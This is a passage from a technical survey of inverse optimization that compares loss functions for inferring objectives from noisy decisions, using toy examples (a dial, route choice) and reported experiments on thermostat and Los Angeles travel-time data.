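Most published statements about the gap are more pessimistic than this calculation. Chan and colleagues write that fits based on suboptimality "do not possess statistical properties". That agrees with the limit of 8 for their absolute gap, but it is too strong for the signed gap. Li and colleagues write that it is unknown whether fitting the gap controls the distance between predicted and true decisions. They consider linear costs and errors with mean zero, and their gap keeps its negative values, so the noise part is zero. If the identifiability condition holds and the candidates are bounded and exclude a zero cost vector, the estimate converges to θ₀, and the predicted decisions converge to the true ones. But this argument does not establish how many records are needed, and with linear costs a small gap does not imply a small distance.

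A guarantee of low loss on new records does not imply that the learned θ is close to the true one. In DIAL with negative gaps set to zero, the average loss is 3.125 at θ = 9 and 3.25 at the true θ, so even a large test set would show a lower loss at the wrong value. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* cites two recent results on how fits of this kind perform on new data. One gives a bound proportional to √(d/N) on the expected gap, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of records. The other gives a bound proportional to d/N on the probability that the learned weights no longer make the true decision optimal. Both assume that the observed decisions are exactly optimal, so neither applies to noisy readings.

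*Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* instead pairs the decision distance with noise added to the optimal decision, and the gap with noise in the objective, where the person solves a slightly perturbed problem and the observer records the solution exactly. DIAL shows why the kind of noise matters. Suppose the person's θ each day is 8 or 12 with equal probability, and the observer reads the dial exactly. The settings at u = 0 are still 4 and 6, but at u = 20 the setting is always 10. The misleading records disappear, and the gap, the first-order loss and the KKT residual all give θ = 10.

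This pairing does not guarantee consistency. If u is 12 and θ takes the values 6 and 14, the settings are 9 and 10, because the stop limits the higher setting to 10. Minimizing either the gap or the decision distance then gives θ = 7, although the average θ is 10.

### Simulations with a known answer

Aswani and colleagues tested the three estimators on simulated data. In the linear example, a person minimizes (θ + u)x for x between −1 and 1. The signal u is uniform between −1 and 1 and the true θ is 1, so the person always chooses −1. The observed decisions contain normal noise with variance 1. The table gives the average error in θ over 100 repetitions.

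| Loss | 10 records | 100 records | 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision distance | 0.262 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| KKT residual | 0.869 | 0.826 | 0.817 |
| First-order loss | 0.555 | 0.489 | 0.478 |

The first-order error stops falling near a value that we can calculate. When θ + u is positive, the candidate predicts −1 correctly, and the loss is (θ + u)e, or zero if e is negative. When θ + u is negative, the candidate predicts 1, and the loss is |θ + u|(2 − e), or zero if e exceeds 2. The expected square is about 0.5(θ + u)² in the first case and 4.99(θ + u)² in the second. Averaging over the signals gives a function of θ proportional to

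0.5(1 + θ)³ + 4.99(1 − θ)³,

which is smallest at θ ≈ 0.52. The predicted error is 0.48, which matches the simulation. A correct candidate still has a positive loss whenever the reading error is positive, and the observer can reduce that loss by bringing the cost θ + u closer to zero. The cost of doing so is a wrong prediction at some signals.

The simulation did not include the ordinary gap, but the same method gives the limit of its estimate. If the observer keeps negative values, the errors cancel and the expected gap is (1 − θ)²/2, which is smallest at the true value, 1. If the observer sets negative values to zero, the limit is about 0.67. In this linear problem, each record's first-order loss equals its gap, so the difference between 0.52 and 1 comes entirely from squaring the losses and discarding negative ones.

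The second simulation uses the cost x² − (θ + u)x from DIAL on a dial from 0 to 1, with a true θ of 0.5. More of the true decisions lie away from the ends of the dial than in the linear example, where all of them are on the boundary. With 1,000 records, the errors were 0.006 for the decision distance, 0.024 for the KKT residual and 0.296 for the first-order loss. The KKT residual did much better than in the linear example.

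A third test fitted this quadratic model to data from a cost whose curvature it could not match, so none of the candidates was correct. With 1,000 records, the prediction error in excess of the noise was 0.0017 for the decision distance, 0.0042 for the first-order loss and 0.0132 for the KKT residual. With 10 records, the KKT residual had the lowest excess error, 0.0168 compared with 0.0216 for the decision distance, and it still had the lowest with 50. Consistency describes what happens with a lot of data, and an inconsistent estimate that varies less from sample to sample can predict better when there are few records.

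### The thermostat data

The real-data test uses one thermostat in Sutardja Dai Hall, a building on the Berkeley campus where occupants can change the set-points through a web application. In each of 100 repetitions, Aswani and colleagues set aside 14,500 randomly chosen records for testing and fitted the two parameters of the thermostat cost function to between 10 and 1,000 of the remaining records. The table gives the mean squared prediction error on the test records, in squared degrees Fahrenheit.

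| Loss | 10 records | 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Decision distance | 1.366 | 1.309 |
| KKT residual | 2.244 | 2.220 |
| First-order loss | 2.298 | 2.214 |

With 1,000 records, the root-mean-square error was about 1.14 °F for the decision distance and 1.49 °F for each of the other two losses. The decision distance predicted better with 10 records than either of the others did with 1,000. A bootstrap test, which resamples the data to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce, gave a p-value below 0.01.

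The factor 1 + θ₁ probably explains part of the difference. It multiplies the slope of the cost at a reading, so it affects both the first-order loss and the KKT residual. Fitting with either loss therefore favours small values of θ₁, which makes predictions less accurate.

Nobody knows the occupants' true θ, so the test can show only which loss predicts better. The test also scores each estimate by the same squared error that the decision distance minimizes, which gives that loss an advantage. Without a comparison to an ordinary regression of set-point on outside temperature, we cannot tell how much the optimization model contributes to the predictions.

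### Searching a grid

Minimizing the decision distance is NP-hard, so Aswani and colleagues propose two methods and prove that both are consistent under suitable conditions. The first, enumeration, computes the average decision distance at each point of a grid over the candidates and keeps the θ with the smallest average. If the objective is not strictly convex, the small tolerance described earlier keeps the loss from jumping between grid points. With a fine enough grid and a small enough tolerance, the result is as close as desired to a parameter that minimizes the exact loss.

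The computation needed for a grid search grows exponentially with the number of parameters. In the linear simulation, every θ from −1 to 1 had to be within 0.01 of a grid point, which required about 100 points. With the same spacing, five parameters would require 100⁵, or ten billion, points, and each point involves solving a convex program whose size grows with the number of records. A grid is practical for the thermostat, which has only two parameters.

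### Averaging the readings first

The second method removes the noise before fitting:

1. For each record, replace the reading with a weighted average of the readings at nearby signals.
2. Choose the θ that minimizes the average suboptimality gap of these smoothed decisions.

The second step is the usual gap fit, so it is convex if θ enters linearly. In DIAL, the averages are 5 at u = 0 and 10 at u = 20. The first has a gap of (5 − θ/2)² and the second has a gap of zero for every θ, so the fit gives θ = 10. The gap is now safe to use because smoothing cancels the errors before the observer computes it, which removes the noise part of the split above and leaves the correct part.

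The running time is polynomial in the number of parameters, but the method may need far more data. Aswani and colleagues prove that, with m signal variables, the largest smoothing error is eventually below n^(−1/(18m)) with high probability, where n is the number of records. For a single signal variable, halving this bound takes 2¹⁸ (about 260,000) times as many records. The bound is pessimistic, and the method did well in their simulations. Its parameter error was 2.7, compared with 8.2 for the first-order loss and 17.8 for the KKT residual, in a problem with a logarithmic objective, exponential constraints, 100 parameters and 1,000 records.

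The proof also requires a strictly convex objective, so that the true decision changes gradually with the signal. With a linear objective, the decision jumps from one corner to another, and averaging across a jump gives a mixture that the person never chose. When Li and colleagues tested the method on a linear problem with noisy decisions, more data did not reduce its average parameter error, which was 2.46 with 50 records and 2.59 with 1,000. They also point out that this kind of smoothing works poorly with many signal variables.

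In the same test, the first-order loss predicted decisions better but estimated parameters worse as the number of records grew from 50 to 1,000. Its decision error fell from 3.90 to 1.60, while its parameter error rose from 3.81 to 4.56.

The second linear problem is an extreme example of the same thing. The cost is the sum of θₖuₖxₖ, with each xₖ between −1 and 1. Minimizing the first-order loss produced estimates close to zero that still predicted every decision correctly, because the optimal decision depends only on the signs of the weights. The problem violates the second part of the identifiability condition, so its parameter errors are not a fair test of any loss.

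### When people are only approximately optimal

So far, the person has chosen an optimal decision for the objective she had that day. Aswani (2017), in *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions Applications to Inverse Approximate Optimization*, allows her to choose any feasible decision whose objective value is within ε₀ of the minimum. The observer sees this decision with an error and wants to estimate both θ₀ and ε₀. The model now predicts a set of decisions for each signal instead of a single one.

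The older estimators cannot separate the person's imprecision from the observer's. In Aswani's example, a person minimizes x² for x between −1 and 1, and ε₀ = 1, so every feasible decision is acceptable. The readings have errors of up to ±r. With either the first-order loss or the KKT residual, the estimate of ε₀ exceeds r/3 however many records there are. The estimate therefore grows without bound as r increases, even though the person's behaviour has not changed.

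Aswani's estimator assumes that the observer knows the range of possible reading errors. It works as follows:

1. For candidate values of ε and θ, take the set of ε-optimal decisions at each signal and enlarge it by the range of the reading error.
2. Compute the squared distance from each reading to this enlarged set, which is zero if the reading lies inside it.
3. Minimize the average of these squared distances plus ε/n.

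The last term is needed because a large ε puts every reading inside the set. This term is small enough to act mainly as a tie-breaker, so the method selects roughly the smallest ε that accounts for the data.

Suppose that in DIAL the person accepts any setting whose cost is within 4 of the minimum. At u = 0 she chooses settings from 3 to 7, and reading errors of up to 1 spread the records from 2 to 8. The middle of this range is 5, which gives θ = 10. Its half-width is 3, and subtracting 1 for the reading error leaves 2, which gives the correct ε of 2² = 4. If the observer wrongly believed that the errors could be as large as 2, the same records would give ε = (3 − 2)² = 1.

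Aswani proves that both estimates converge to the true values with probability one. The proof requires every acceptable decision and every error within the known range to be possible, so that readings near the ends of the range eventually appear. It also requires an identifiability condition, roughly that no other θ can account for the data with a smaller ε. The traveller who takes D out of habit does not fit these assumptions, because she takes only B or D and never the other roads within the same tolerance.

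The computation uses a grid again, now over ε as well as θ. In an example with one unknown parameter and at most 1,000 records, the estimated sets of acceptable decisions approached the true ones as the data grew, while those from the first-order loss and the KKT residual did not. The whole comparison took about three hours to run.

Normally distributed errors are unbounded, so the theorem does not cover them. Aswani suggests assuming a range that grows in proportion to √(2 log n), where n is the number of records, but does not prove that this works. A maximum-likelihood estimate would be more natural, but it requires integrals over the set of acceptable decisions, which changes with θ and ε. For fixed values of both, random sampling can approximate the integrals in polynomial time, so a grid search is possible. Aswani leaves open how to design a consistent estimator for unbounded errors.

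## Smoothing the decision problem: Fenchel–Young losses

Minimizing the decision distance is consistent but slow, because with linear costs the predicted decision jumps from corner to corner. Li and colleagues remove the jumps by adding a curved term to the forward problem:

minimize c·x + τΩ(x) over all x in X(u).

The cost vector c depends on θ and u, and the observer chooses the smoothing weight τ > 0. The function Ω is strongly convex, meaning its curvature never falls below some positive level. A common choice is Ω(x) = ½‖x‖². The smoothed problem has exactly one optimal decision, x_τ, which changes gradually with θ. If the original problem also has only one optimal decision, x_τ approaches it as τ shrinks to zero.

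The loss is the suboptimality gap of the smoothed problem:

ℓ(u, y; θ) = c·y + τΩ(y) − min over x in X(u) of [c·x + τΩ(x)].

This is a Fenchel–Young loss, named after the inequality that makes it nonnegative when y is feasible. Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2019) developed the family in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* for tasks such as classification and ranking. With τ = 0, the formula gives the ordinary gap. Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025) point out in *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization* that this gap is therefore also a Fenchel–Young loss, without smoothing.

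### A slope at every θ

If c is linear in θ, the loss is convex in θ for the same reason as the ordinary gap. The smoothing terms do not contain c, so the loss is still a maximum of linear functions.

The ordinary gap has a kink wherever two decisions tie, because each of them gives a different slope. The smoothed problem has no ties, so the loss has a single slope everywhere. If c changes by a small amount d, the first term changes by d·y. The minimum changes by d·x_τ, since a small shift in the minimizer has no first-order effect on the minimum. The slope with respect to c is therefore

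y − x_τ,

the observed decision minus the smoothed prediction. To get the slope in θ, the observer multiplies this by the rate at which c changes with θ. Nothing in the calculation requires differentiating the forward solver.

Li and colleagues use this slope in stochastic gradient descent. At each step they draw a small batch of records, solve the smoothed problem for each one, and move θ against the average slope. The work per step does not grow with the total number of records. For some feasible sets, x_τ has an explicit formula. For example, if every component of x must lie between −1 and 1 and Ω is ½‖x‖², component k of x_τ is −c_k/τ, cut off at −1 and 1.

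Blondel, Llinares-López and colleagues (2022) extend the losses to general objectives, including neural networks, in *Learning Energy Networks with Generalized Fenchel-Young Losses*. The slope is still the difference between a term for the observed decision and a term for the prediction, but the loss is generally not convex when θ enters the objective nonlinearly.

### Softmax choices in ROUTES

For a choice from a list, a natural smoothing term is the negative entropy, Σ p_r log p_r, where p_r is the fraction of trips on road r. It is lowest when the trips are spread evenly. To find the smoothed choice, we set the slope of the smoothed cost to the same value for every road:

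cost of r + τ(log p_r + 1) = constant.

Hence p_r is proportional to exp(−cost of r/τ). This rule is called softmax. The cheapest road gets the largest share, but every road gets some. A traveller who takes B has p_B = 1 and zero entropy, and the loss becomes

cost of B + τ log Σ exp(−cost of r/τ) = −τ log p_B.

With τ = 1 this is the negative log-likelihood of B, which is the standard loss of logistic regression.

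| Objective | Ordinary gap | Softmax loss | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 1 | 1.32 | 27% |
| w = 1/11 | 0 | 0.73 | 48% |
| w = 0.2 | 0 | 0.47 | 62% |
| w = 2/7 | 0 | 0.75 | 47% |
| w = 0.5 | 3 | 3.05 | 5% |
| Both weights zero | 0 | log 3 ≈ 1.10 | 33% |

Under the softmax loss, the all-zero objective no longer ties with the best candidates. It predicts equal shares for all three roads and has a higher loss than any weight from 1/11 to 2/7.

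The softmax loss also picks a single weight from that interval. Its minimum is at w = 0.2 − 0.0096τ, or about 0.19 for τ = 1. As τ shrinks, the estimate approaches 0.2, where B's objective value is 1.2 lower than both A's and C's. The true weight is also 0.2, but this is a coincidence of the example. Every weight in the interval is still consistent with the choice of B, and the smoothing only breaks the tie among them.

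With entropy smoothing, we still need to fix the scale of the weights. Doubling both weights at w = 0.2 lowers the loss from 0.47 to 0.17, and larger weights bring it as close to zero as we like, so the fitted weights for a traveller who always takes B would grow without limit. This is because doubling the weights has the same effect on the predicted shares as halving τ. With quadratic smoothing, the loss reaches exactly zero once B's cost is at least τ below that of every other road. With τ = 1, that happens for every w from 2/11 to 3/14 (about 0.18 to 0.21).

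Smoothing also reduces the influence of the inferior road D, which the traveller takes one day in ten, on the estimate of w. The ordinary gap gave w = 1/11. With all four roads on the list, the softmax loss gives w = 0.19 for τ = 1 and w = 0.12 for τ = 0.1, and the estimate approaches 1/11 as τ goes to zero.

### What the theorems guarantee

Li and colleagues assume linear costs. Like Aswani and colleagues, they also assume that almost every signal has a unique optimal decision and that reading errors have mean zero and finite variance and do not depend on the signal. As with the signed gap, such errors do not move the minimum of the expected loss, because the added term τΩ(y) does not involve θ.

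Their main result, adapted from the 2022 paper by Blondel and colleagues, bounds the decision error, which is the average squared distance between the predicted and the true decisions:

decision error ≤ 2 × smoothing error + (4/τ) × excess loss.

The smoothing error is the average squared distance between x_τ and the unsmoothed prediction for the same θ. The excess loss is the expected loss at θ minus the lowest expected loss of any candidate.

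The smoothed problem has a curvature of at least τ, so by the ranking of losses, the squared distance from x_τ to the true decision is at most 2/τ times the loss at the true decision. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the true decision and the unsmoothed prediction is at most the sum of their distances to x_τ. The bound follows because the square of a sum of two distances is at most twice the sum of their squares.

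This argument works only if some candidate's smoothed decisions equal the true ones at every signal, so that the lowest expected loss consists only of noise. The first version of the theorem omits this condition, and without it the bound can fail. Suppose a person minimizes (θ + u)x for x between −1 and 1, the true θ is 0, and u is tiny compared with τ. One time in ten, u is positive and the person chooses −1; otherwise u is negative and she chooses 1. Her average decision is 0.8. With quadratic smoothing, the prediction is about −θ/τ, so the fit gives θ = −0.8τ. The unsmoothed problem then predicts 1 at every signal, and the decision error is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The excess loss is zero and the smoothing error is 0.04, so the bound would be only 0.08.

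The second version adds such a condition, which Li and colleagues concede could be strong. But the condition allows a different θ for each signal, whereas the argument needs a single θ for all signals.

The example also shows where the bias comes from. With quadratic smoothing, a small τ leaves a corner decision unchanged unless the signal brings the person close to a tie. In ROUTES at w = 0.2, the smoothed choice is exactly B for every τ up to 1.2. If the feasible set is a ball, smoothing has no effect when τ is below the length of the cost vector divided by the radius.

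Li and colleagues bound the error for a finite number of records, n, only when the feasible set is a ball. The bound has one term proportional to τ² and another proportional to the sampling error divided by τ. If the sampling error shrinks like 1/√n, the best τ shrinks like n^(−1/6) and the bound shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes eight times as many records. For other feasible sets, they prove that the smoothing error vanishes as τ goes to zero, but they don't establish how fast.

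If the decision error goes to zero and no other candidate predicts the same decisions as the true θ, the estimate converges to the true θ, though no rate is given. The true regret also goes to zero with the decision error. Li and colleagues state that the regret is at most B times the decision error, where B bounds the average squared length of the true cost vector. That cannot be right in general, since halving all costs halves the regret but divides B by four. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which they use, bounds the regret by the square root of this product.

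If the forward problem is already curved, its solution has no jumps for smoothing to remove, and smoothing adds bias. In DIAL with quadratic smoothing, the predicted setting at u = 0 becomes θ/(2 + τ). Matching the average reading of 5 then requires an estimate of 10 + 5τ, if the observer allows values above 10.

### Experiments

Li and colleagues compared the Fenchel–Young fit with the KKT residual, the first-order loss and the method that first averages nearby readings. The table covers four simulated problems. Each has ten parameters, all with a true value of 0.5, and 1,000 records with normal noise of variance 1 in every component. Each cell gives the total parameter error and then the decision error, averaged over 100 repetitions.

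| Forward problem | Fenchel–Young | Averaging first | KKT residual | First-order loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, total of x limited | 0.38 / 1.33 | 2.59 / 2.64 | 4.96 / 8.40 | 4.56 / 1.60 |
| Linear, components from −1 to 1 | 0.26 / 0.50 | 0.69 / 1.39 | 4.96 / 9.95 | 1.77 / 3.54 |
| Quadratic, components from 0 to 1 | 0.52 / 0.01 | 1.36 / 0.05 | no solution | 7.74 / 0.74 |
| Linear, ball | 0.23 / 0.01 | no solution | 4.98 / 1.18 | no solution |

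Setting all ten parameters to zero would give a parameter error of 5, so the KKT fits learned almost nothing. The Fenchel–Young fit had the lowest error in every row, though in the first row its decisions were only moderately better than those of the first-order loss.

Smoothing explains only part of this improvement. Li and colleagues also tested several values of τ, including τ = 0, which gives the ordinary signed gap. In the second problem, the errors hardly changed between τ = 0 and τ = 0.5, so the advantage over the first-order loss there must come from keeping the sign of the gap and not squaring it. In the first and fourth problems, however, the errors fell sharply as soon as τ was positive.

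In the fifth problem, only the signs of the weights affect the decision. The Fenchel–Young fit predicted every decision correctly and avoided the near-zero weights that the other three methods produced. Its parameter error was still about 2.2 (weights of zero give 5.5), because τ, not the data, sets the scale of the estimate.

With exact observations, the older losses can be better than the Fenchel–Young loss. In the first problem, with 1,000 noiseless records, the KKT residual and the first-order loss both had a parameter error of 0.04 and predicted every decision correctly, while the Fenchel–Young fit had a parameter error of 0.18 and a decision error of 0.53.

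The method's speed depends on how easily the observer can compute the smoothed decision. The second problem has a formula for this decision, and 100 fits to 1,000 records took 3 seconds, compared with 54 seconds for the first-order loss, 63 seconds for the KKT residual and 53 minutes for averaging first. In the first problem, Li and colleagues called a solver at every step, and their method took 97 seconds, longer than the first-order loss (79 seconds) or the KKT residual (50 seconds).

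The real-data test used Uber's published average travel times for 2018 and 2019 between 45 neighbouring census tracts in downtown Los Angeles. The observed decision was the fastest route across the area at a given time, and the signal was a set of 12 features such as wind speed, visibility and time of day. With 93 links between tracts, the model had 1,116 parameters, far too many for a grid search. The comparison included the maximum optimality margin method of Sun, Liu and Li, which looks for costs that satisfy the optimality conditions by a margin. The table shows the results on test data for the full two years.

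| Method | Decision error | Extra travel time | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenchel–Young | 1.89 | 0.84% | 11 |
| Maximum optimality margin | 4.64 | 3.26% | 1,218 |
| KKT residual | 7.07 | 12.40% | 281 |
| Averaging first | 6.78 | 29.28% | 839 |
| First-order loss | 7.17 | 30.41% | 256 |

These differences are large, but Li and colleagues computed the routes from recorded travel times instead of observing drivers' choices. The test therefore measures how well each method predicts the fastest route, not how well it learns drivers' preferences. The researchers did not compare the methods with an ordinary regression of travel times on the 12 features, although the same data would have allowed it.

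### When smoothing describes behaviour

Suppose a person optimizes exactly but misjudges the costs a little each time. Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020) prove in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* that her average decision solves a smoothed problem without noise, in which the distribution of her errors determines Ω. If she chooses one item from a list and her errors follow a Gumbel distribution, Ω is the negative entropy and the softmax gives her choice probabilities. Economists have long used this model of choice, and reward learning methods such as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning also use it.

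If people do choose this way and the observer uses the matching Ω and τ, the smoothing introduces no bias, because the expected loss depends only on the average decision, which the true θ reproduces exactly. Under regularity conditions, the error of the estimate is approximately normal and shrinks like 1/√n. *Learning from samples* (2025), a paper on inverse problems over measures, likewise assumes that the observed distribution solves the smoothed problem.

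Mistakes then become informative. A traveller with w = 0.2 and τ = 1 takes B on 62% of days and A and C on 19% each. An observer can work out both w and τ from these shares, whereas error-free choices from one fixed list would only narrow w to an interval.

In simulations by Li and colleagues, more data did not correct the Fenchel–Young estimate when the smoothing did not match the noise. In one version of the second problem, they added normal noise with variance 1 to the costs instead of the readings, and kept quadratic smoothing with τ = 0.1. The parameter error was 1.67 with 100 records and 1.69 with 1,000. The other methods did worse, with errors between 2.0 and 4.9. We calculate that the Fenchel–Young estimate of each parameter approaches about 0.33 instead of the true 0.5, because the fit matches the average smoothed decision to the average observed one. Ten errors of 0.17 add up to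 the reported figure. Smoothing that matched the normal noise would have led to 0.5.

The noise model is also useful purely as a computational tool. Berthet and colleagues estimate the smoothed decision by adding random noise to the costs, running an ordinary solver and averaging its answers, so the method also works for whole-number decisions. One run per training step can be enough, because the random errors average out over many steps. In one test, they trained a neural network on 10,000 images of game maps, each paired with its lowest-cost path. Using a single noisy solution per training step, the network learned to predict the paths on new maps.

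In that test, the paths were exactly optimal, and noise was added only to give the loss a useful slope. In such cases, the observer can choose τ by how well the model predicts new records, but should not treat the softmax shares as forecasts. For a traveller who takes B every day, the fitted model with τ = 1 still gives A and C a combined share of 37%.

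## Choosing among objectives that explain the same decisions

For a traveller who takes B every day, every w from 1/11 to 2/7 has a suboptimality gap and a decision distance of zero. Smoothing only breaks the tie among these values, and observing her take B for another year would not narrow the interval.

### The compatible cone

In a linear problem, the compatible cone of a decision is the set of all cost vectors under which that decision is optimal. It is a cone because multiplying a cost vector by a positive number does not change which decision is best. With constraints aᵢ·x ≥ bᵢ, the cone consists of all sums Σ πᵢaᵢ with πᵢ ≥ 0, where the sum includes only the constraints that the decision meets with equality.

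Suppose a person sets two dials, each from 0 to 10, to minimize a linear cost, and turns both to 0. Only the two lower-limit constraints hold with equality, and their vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The compatible cone therefore contains every cost vector with no negative component, which is a quarter of the plane. If she had chosen (0, 5), only the first dial's lower-limit constraint would hold with equality. The cost vector would then have to be a nonnegative multiple of (1, 0), so the observer would know it up to scale.

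Decisions as informative as (0, 5) are rare. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* proves that if the feasible set is bounded and the cost vector comes from a distribution with a density, the optimum is a single corner with probability one. At a corner in n dimensions, at least n linearly independent constraints hold with equality, so the cone of cost vectors that make the corner optimal has n dimensions. The cone depends only on the corner, so a thousand records of the same decision give the same cone as a single record. Allowing small violations of the optimality conditions doesn't narrow the cone, because every vector in it already satisfies them exactly.

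In ROUTES, a cost vector has a weight on time and a weight on tolls. The compatible cone of B lies between the directions (1, 10) and (2, 5), which correspond to w = 1/11 and w = 2/7. Inside the cone, B is the only best road, while on the edges it ties with C or A.

### The all-zero objective and the price of excluding it

The all-zero cost vector belongs to every compatible cone, so its gap is zero whatever the person did. If the records are feasible but imperfect, the true weights have a positive average gap, so minimizing the gap without restricting the weights would favor all-zero weights over the true ones.

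A normalization excludes these weights and fixes the scale, but every common choice has a drawback. Requiring θ to have length 1 allows every direction but makes the fitting problem nonconvex, because the unit sphere is not a convex set. To avoid this, the observer can require the largest absolute weight to be 1. This means solving two linear programs for each weight, one with that weight fixed at 1 and one with it fixed at −1, and keeping the best result.

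Requiring the weights to be nonnegative and add up to 1 means solving only one program, but it assumes that the observer knows their signs. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* gives an example with the constraints x₁ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≥ x₂ and the decision (0, 0). The compatible cone lies between (1, 0) and (1, −1), and (1, 0) is the only vector in it that meets the requirement. The data seem to have identified the objective, although a person with the cost vector (2, −1) would have made the same decision. The vector (1, 0) also predicts poorly, because it makes every point with x₁ = 0 and x₂ ≤ 0 optimal.

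Normalization does not exclude objectives that are flat in some directions. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who chooses x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. Converted to costs, she minimizes −x₁ + (1 − 2u)x₂, where the signal u is 0 or 1, so she chooses (1, −1) when u = 0 and (1, 1) when u = 1. The candidate objective −x₁ has a gap of zero on every record she could produce, but it makes every value of x₂ optimal, so a solver that uses it may choose the wrong x₂ every time.

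### When the choice matters

As long as the traveller faces the same three roads, every weight inside the interval predicts B, so it doesn't matter which one the observer picks. Now suppose a new road, E, opens with a time of 14 and a toll of 4. Its cost is 4 + 10w.

| Road | Cost at w = 0.2 (true) | Cost at w = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.8 | 7.08 |
| B | 5.6 | 6.86 |
| C | 6.8 | 8.83 |
| E | 6.0 | 6.70 |

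The weight 0.27 explained the choice of B perfectly. A navigation app that used it would now send the traveller down E, and she would lose 0.4 compared with B. The weights above 1/4 make up about 18% of the interval, and all of them lead to this mistake.

Some questions have nearly the same answer for every compatible weight. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) discusses tests of whether an old decision is still good enough after conditions change, and points out that ambiguity about the weights is harmless if all the compatible weights give nearly the same gap in the new setting. If the traveller keeps taking B after E opens, her gap is max(0, 8w − 2), which is at most 2/7 anywhere in the interval. An observer who doesn't know w can still tell her that she loses at most 2/7 by ignoring E.

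### A prior guess or a centre

One rule, which Ahuja and Orlin used for a single decision, is to choose the compatible objective nearest to a prior guess. Unless the guess is compatible, the nearest compatible objective lies on the boundary of the compatible set, where the observed decision ties with another. In ROUTES, a guess of 0.5 leads to w = 2/7, under which E is the best choice once that road opens. The rule makes sense when the guess is based on real information, such as measured travel times.

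Without such a guess, the observer can choose a vector at the center of the set of compatible cost vectors, which can be defined in more than one way. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, use the circumcenter, the axis of the narrowest circular cone that contains the whole set. They chose it because it minimizes the largest possible angle to the true cost vector, and a small angle limits the true regret, as the next section explains. Scroccaro, Atasoy and Esfahani (2025), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, propose the incenter, the axis of the widest circular cone that fits inside the set. This is the direction farthest from the set's boundary.

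In ROUTES the two centres coincide. The directions (1, 10) and (2, 5) make angles of 5.7° and 21.8° with the toll axis. The angle halfway between them is 13.8°, which gives w ≈ 0.197. B is still optimal at this weight when E opens. But angles depend on units. If we measure time in tens of minutes instead of minutes, the same construction gives w ≈ 0.150. Both values fit the data perfectly, so we cannot use the data to choose the units.

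A cone in the plane has only two edges, so the incenter and circumcenter both lie halfway between them. With three weights, the two centres can differ. Suppose the cone is narrow and its cross-section is almost exactly a right triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. The circumcenter, the centre of the smallest circle around the triangle, is the midpoint of the longest side, 2.5 from the farthest corner. The incenter, the centre of the largest circle inside the triangle, is 1 from each side and about 3.2 from the farthest corner. The circumcenter is therefore closer to the true objective in the worst case, but it lies on the boundary, where the observed decision ties with another and a slight change in the data could make the estimate incompatible. Scroccaro and colleagues describe the incenter as most robust to changes in the data and the circumcenter as most robust to an unfavourable true objective.

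The incenter is also much easier to compute. To evaluate a candidate for the circumcenter, the observer has to find the compatible vector farthest from it, which is NP-hard in general. For the incenter, the observer looks for weights that make the observed decision y cheaper than every alternative x by a margin proportional to the difference between their features:

minimize ‖θ‖ subject to θ·(φ(x, u) − φ(y, u)) ≥ ‖φ(x, u) − φ(y, u)‖ for every record and every alternative x.

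If θ has length L, the constraints keep it at an angle of at least arcsin(1/L) from the boundary, so the shortest θ has the largest angle from the boundary. The program is convex and needs no normalization, since the all-zero vector violates the constraints, but it requires the compatible set to have an interior. In ROUTES, with weights a on time and b on tolls, the constraints are 4b − 10a ≥ 10.77 for road A and 10a − b ≥ 10.05 for road C. The shortest solution is a ≈ 1.70 and b ≈ 6.94, which again gives w ≈ 0.197.

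Scroccaro and colleagues tested these rules on simulated people who make six yes-or-no decisions under four constraints. The observer saw up to 100 choices, all exactly optimal. The incenter clearly beat the circumcenter, an arbitrary compatible vector, an older cutting-plane method and the decision-distance fit. Its cost vectors were closer to the true ones, and its decisions were closer to the person's and achieved lower values of the true objective. Only two variants that replace the circular cone with an ellipsoidal one did as well. The full set of runs took 98 seconds for the incenter, 1,323 for the circumcenter, and 915 and 1,345 for the ellipsoidal variants.

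The circumcenter did worse on true cost, the measure that motivated it. This doesn't contradict its guarantee, which covers the worst case, because the experiment measured averages. Scroccaro and colleagues suggest that the three successful methods did well because they all stay away from the boundary.

### Adding a margin to the gap

When people make mistakes, there may be no nonzero cost vector that fits every record, and the incenter program then has no solution. Scroccaro and colleagues let each record j fall short of its margin by an amount βⱼ and minimize the average shortfall, plus a small penalty on the size of the weights:

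minimize κ‖θ‖² + (1/N) Σ βⱼ subject to θ·(φ(yⱼ, uⱼ) − φ(x, uⱼ)) + d(yⱼ, x) ≤ βⱼ for every alternative x.

Here d is any measure of the distance between two decisions, and κ is a small positive number. The smallest βⱼ that satisfies the constraints is the largest value of the left side, so each record contributes

ℓ(u, y; θ) = max over x in X(u) of [θ·(φ(y, u) − φ(x, u)) + d(y, x)].

This is the augmented suboptimality loss. It equals the ordinary gap when d = 0, and it is convex in θ for the same reason that gap is. The all-zero objective now has a loss equal to the distance from y to the farthest alternative, instead of zero.

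In ROUTES, let d be 1 for any two different roads. For a traveller who takes B, the loss is then

max(0, 1 + 10a − 4b, 1 − 10a + b).

The all-zero weights have a loss of 1. The smallest weights with a loss of zero are a = 1/6 and b = 2/3. They give w = 0.2, the weight at which B beats A and C by the same amount. This again matches the true weight only by coincidence. Changing the units of time does not change this estimate, but changing the distance does, since the incenter's margins gave 0.197.

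The augmented loss also avoids a weakness of the ordinary gap, which can be small even when the predicted decision x̂ differs from the observed decision y. The maximum in the augmented loss includes x̂ as one of the alternatives, and for any feasible y, the objective value of x̂ under the candidate θ is no higher than that of y. The loss is therefore at least d(y, x̂), even when the objective has no curvature. At w = 0.29, the predicted road is A, which is not the observed road, but the ordinary gap is only 0.06, while the augmented loss is 1.06.

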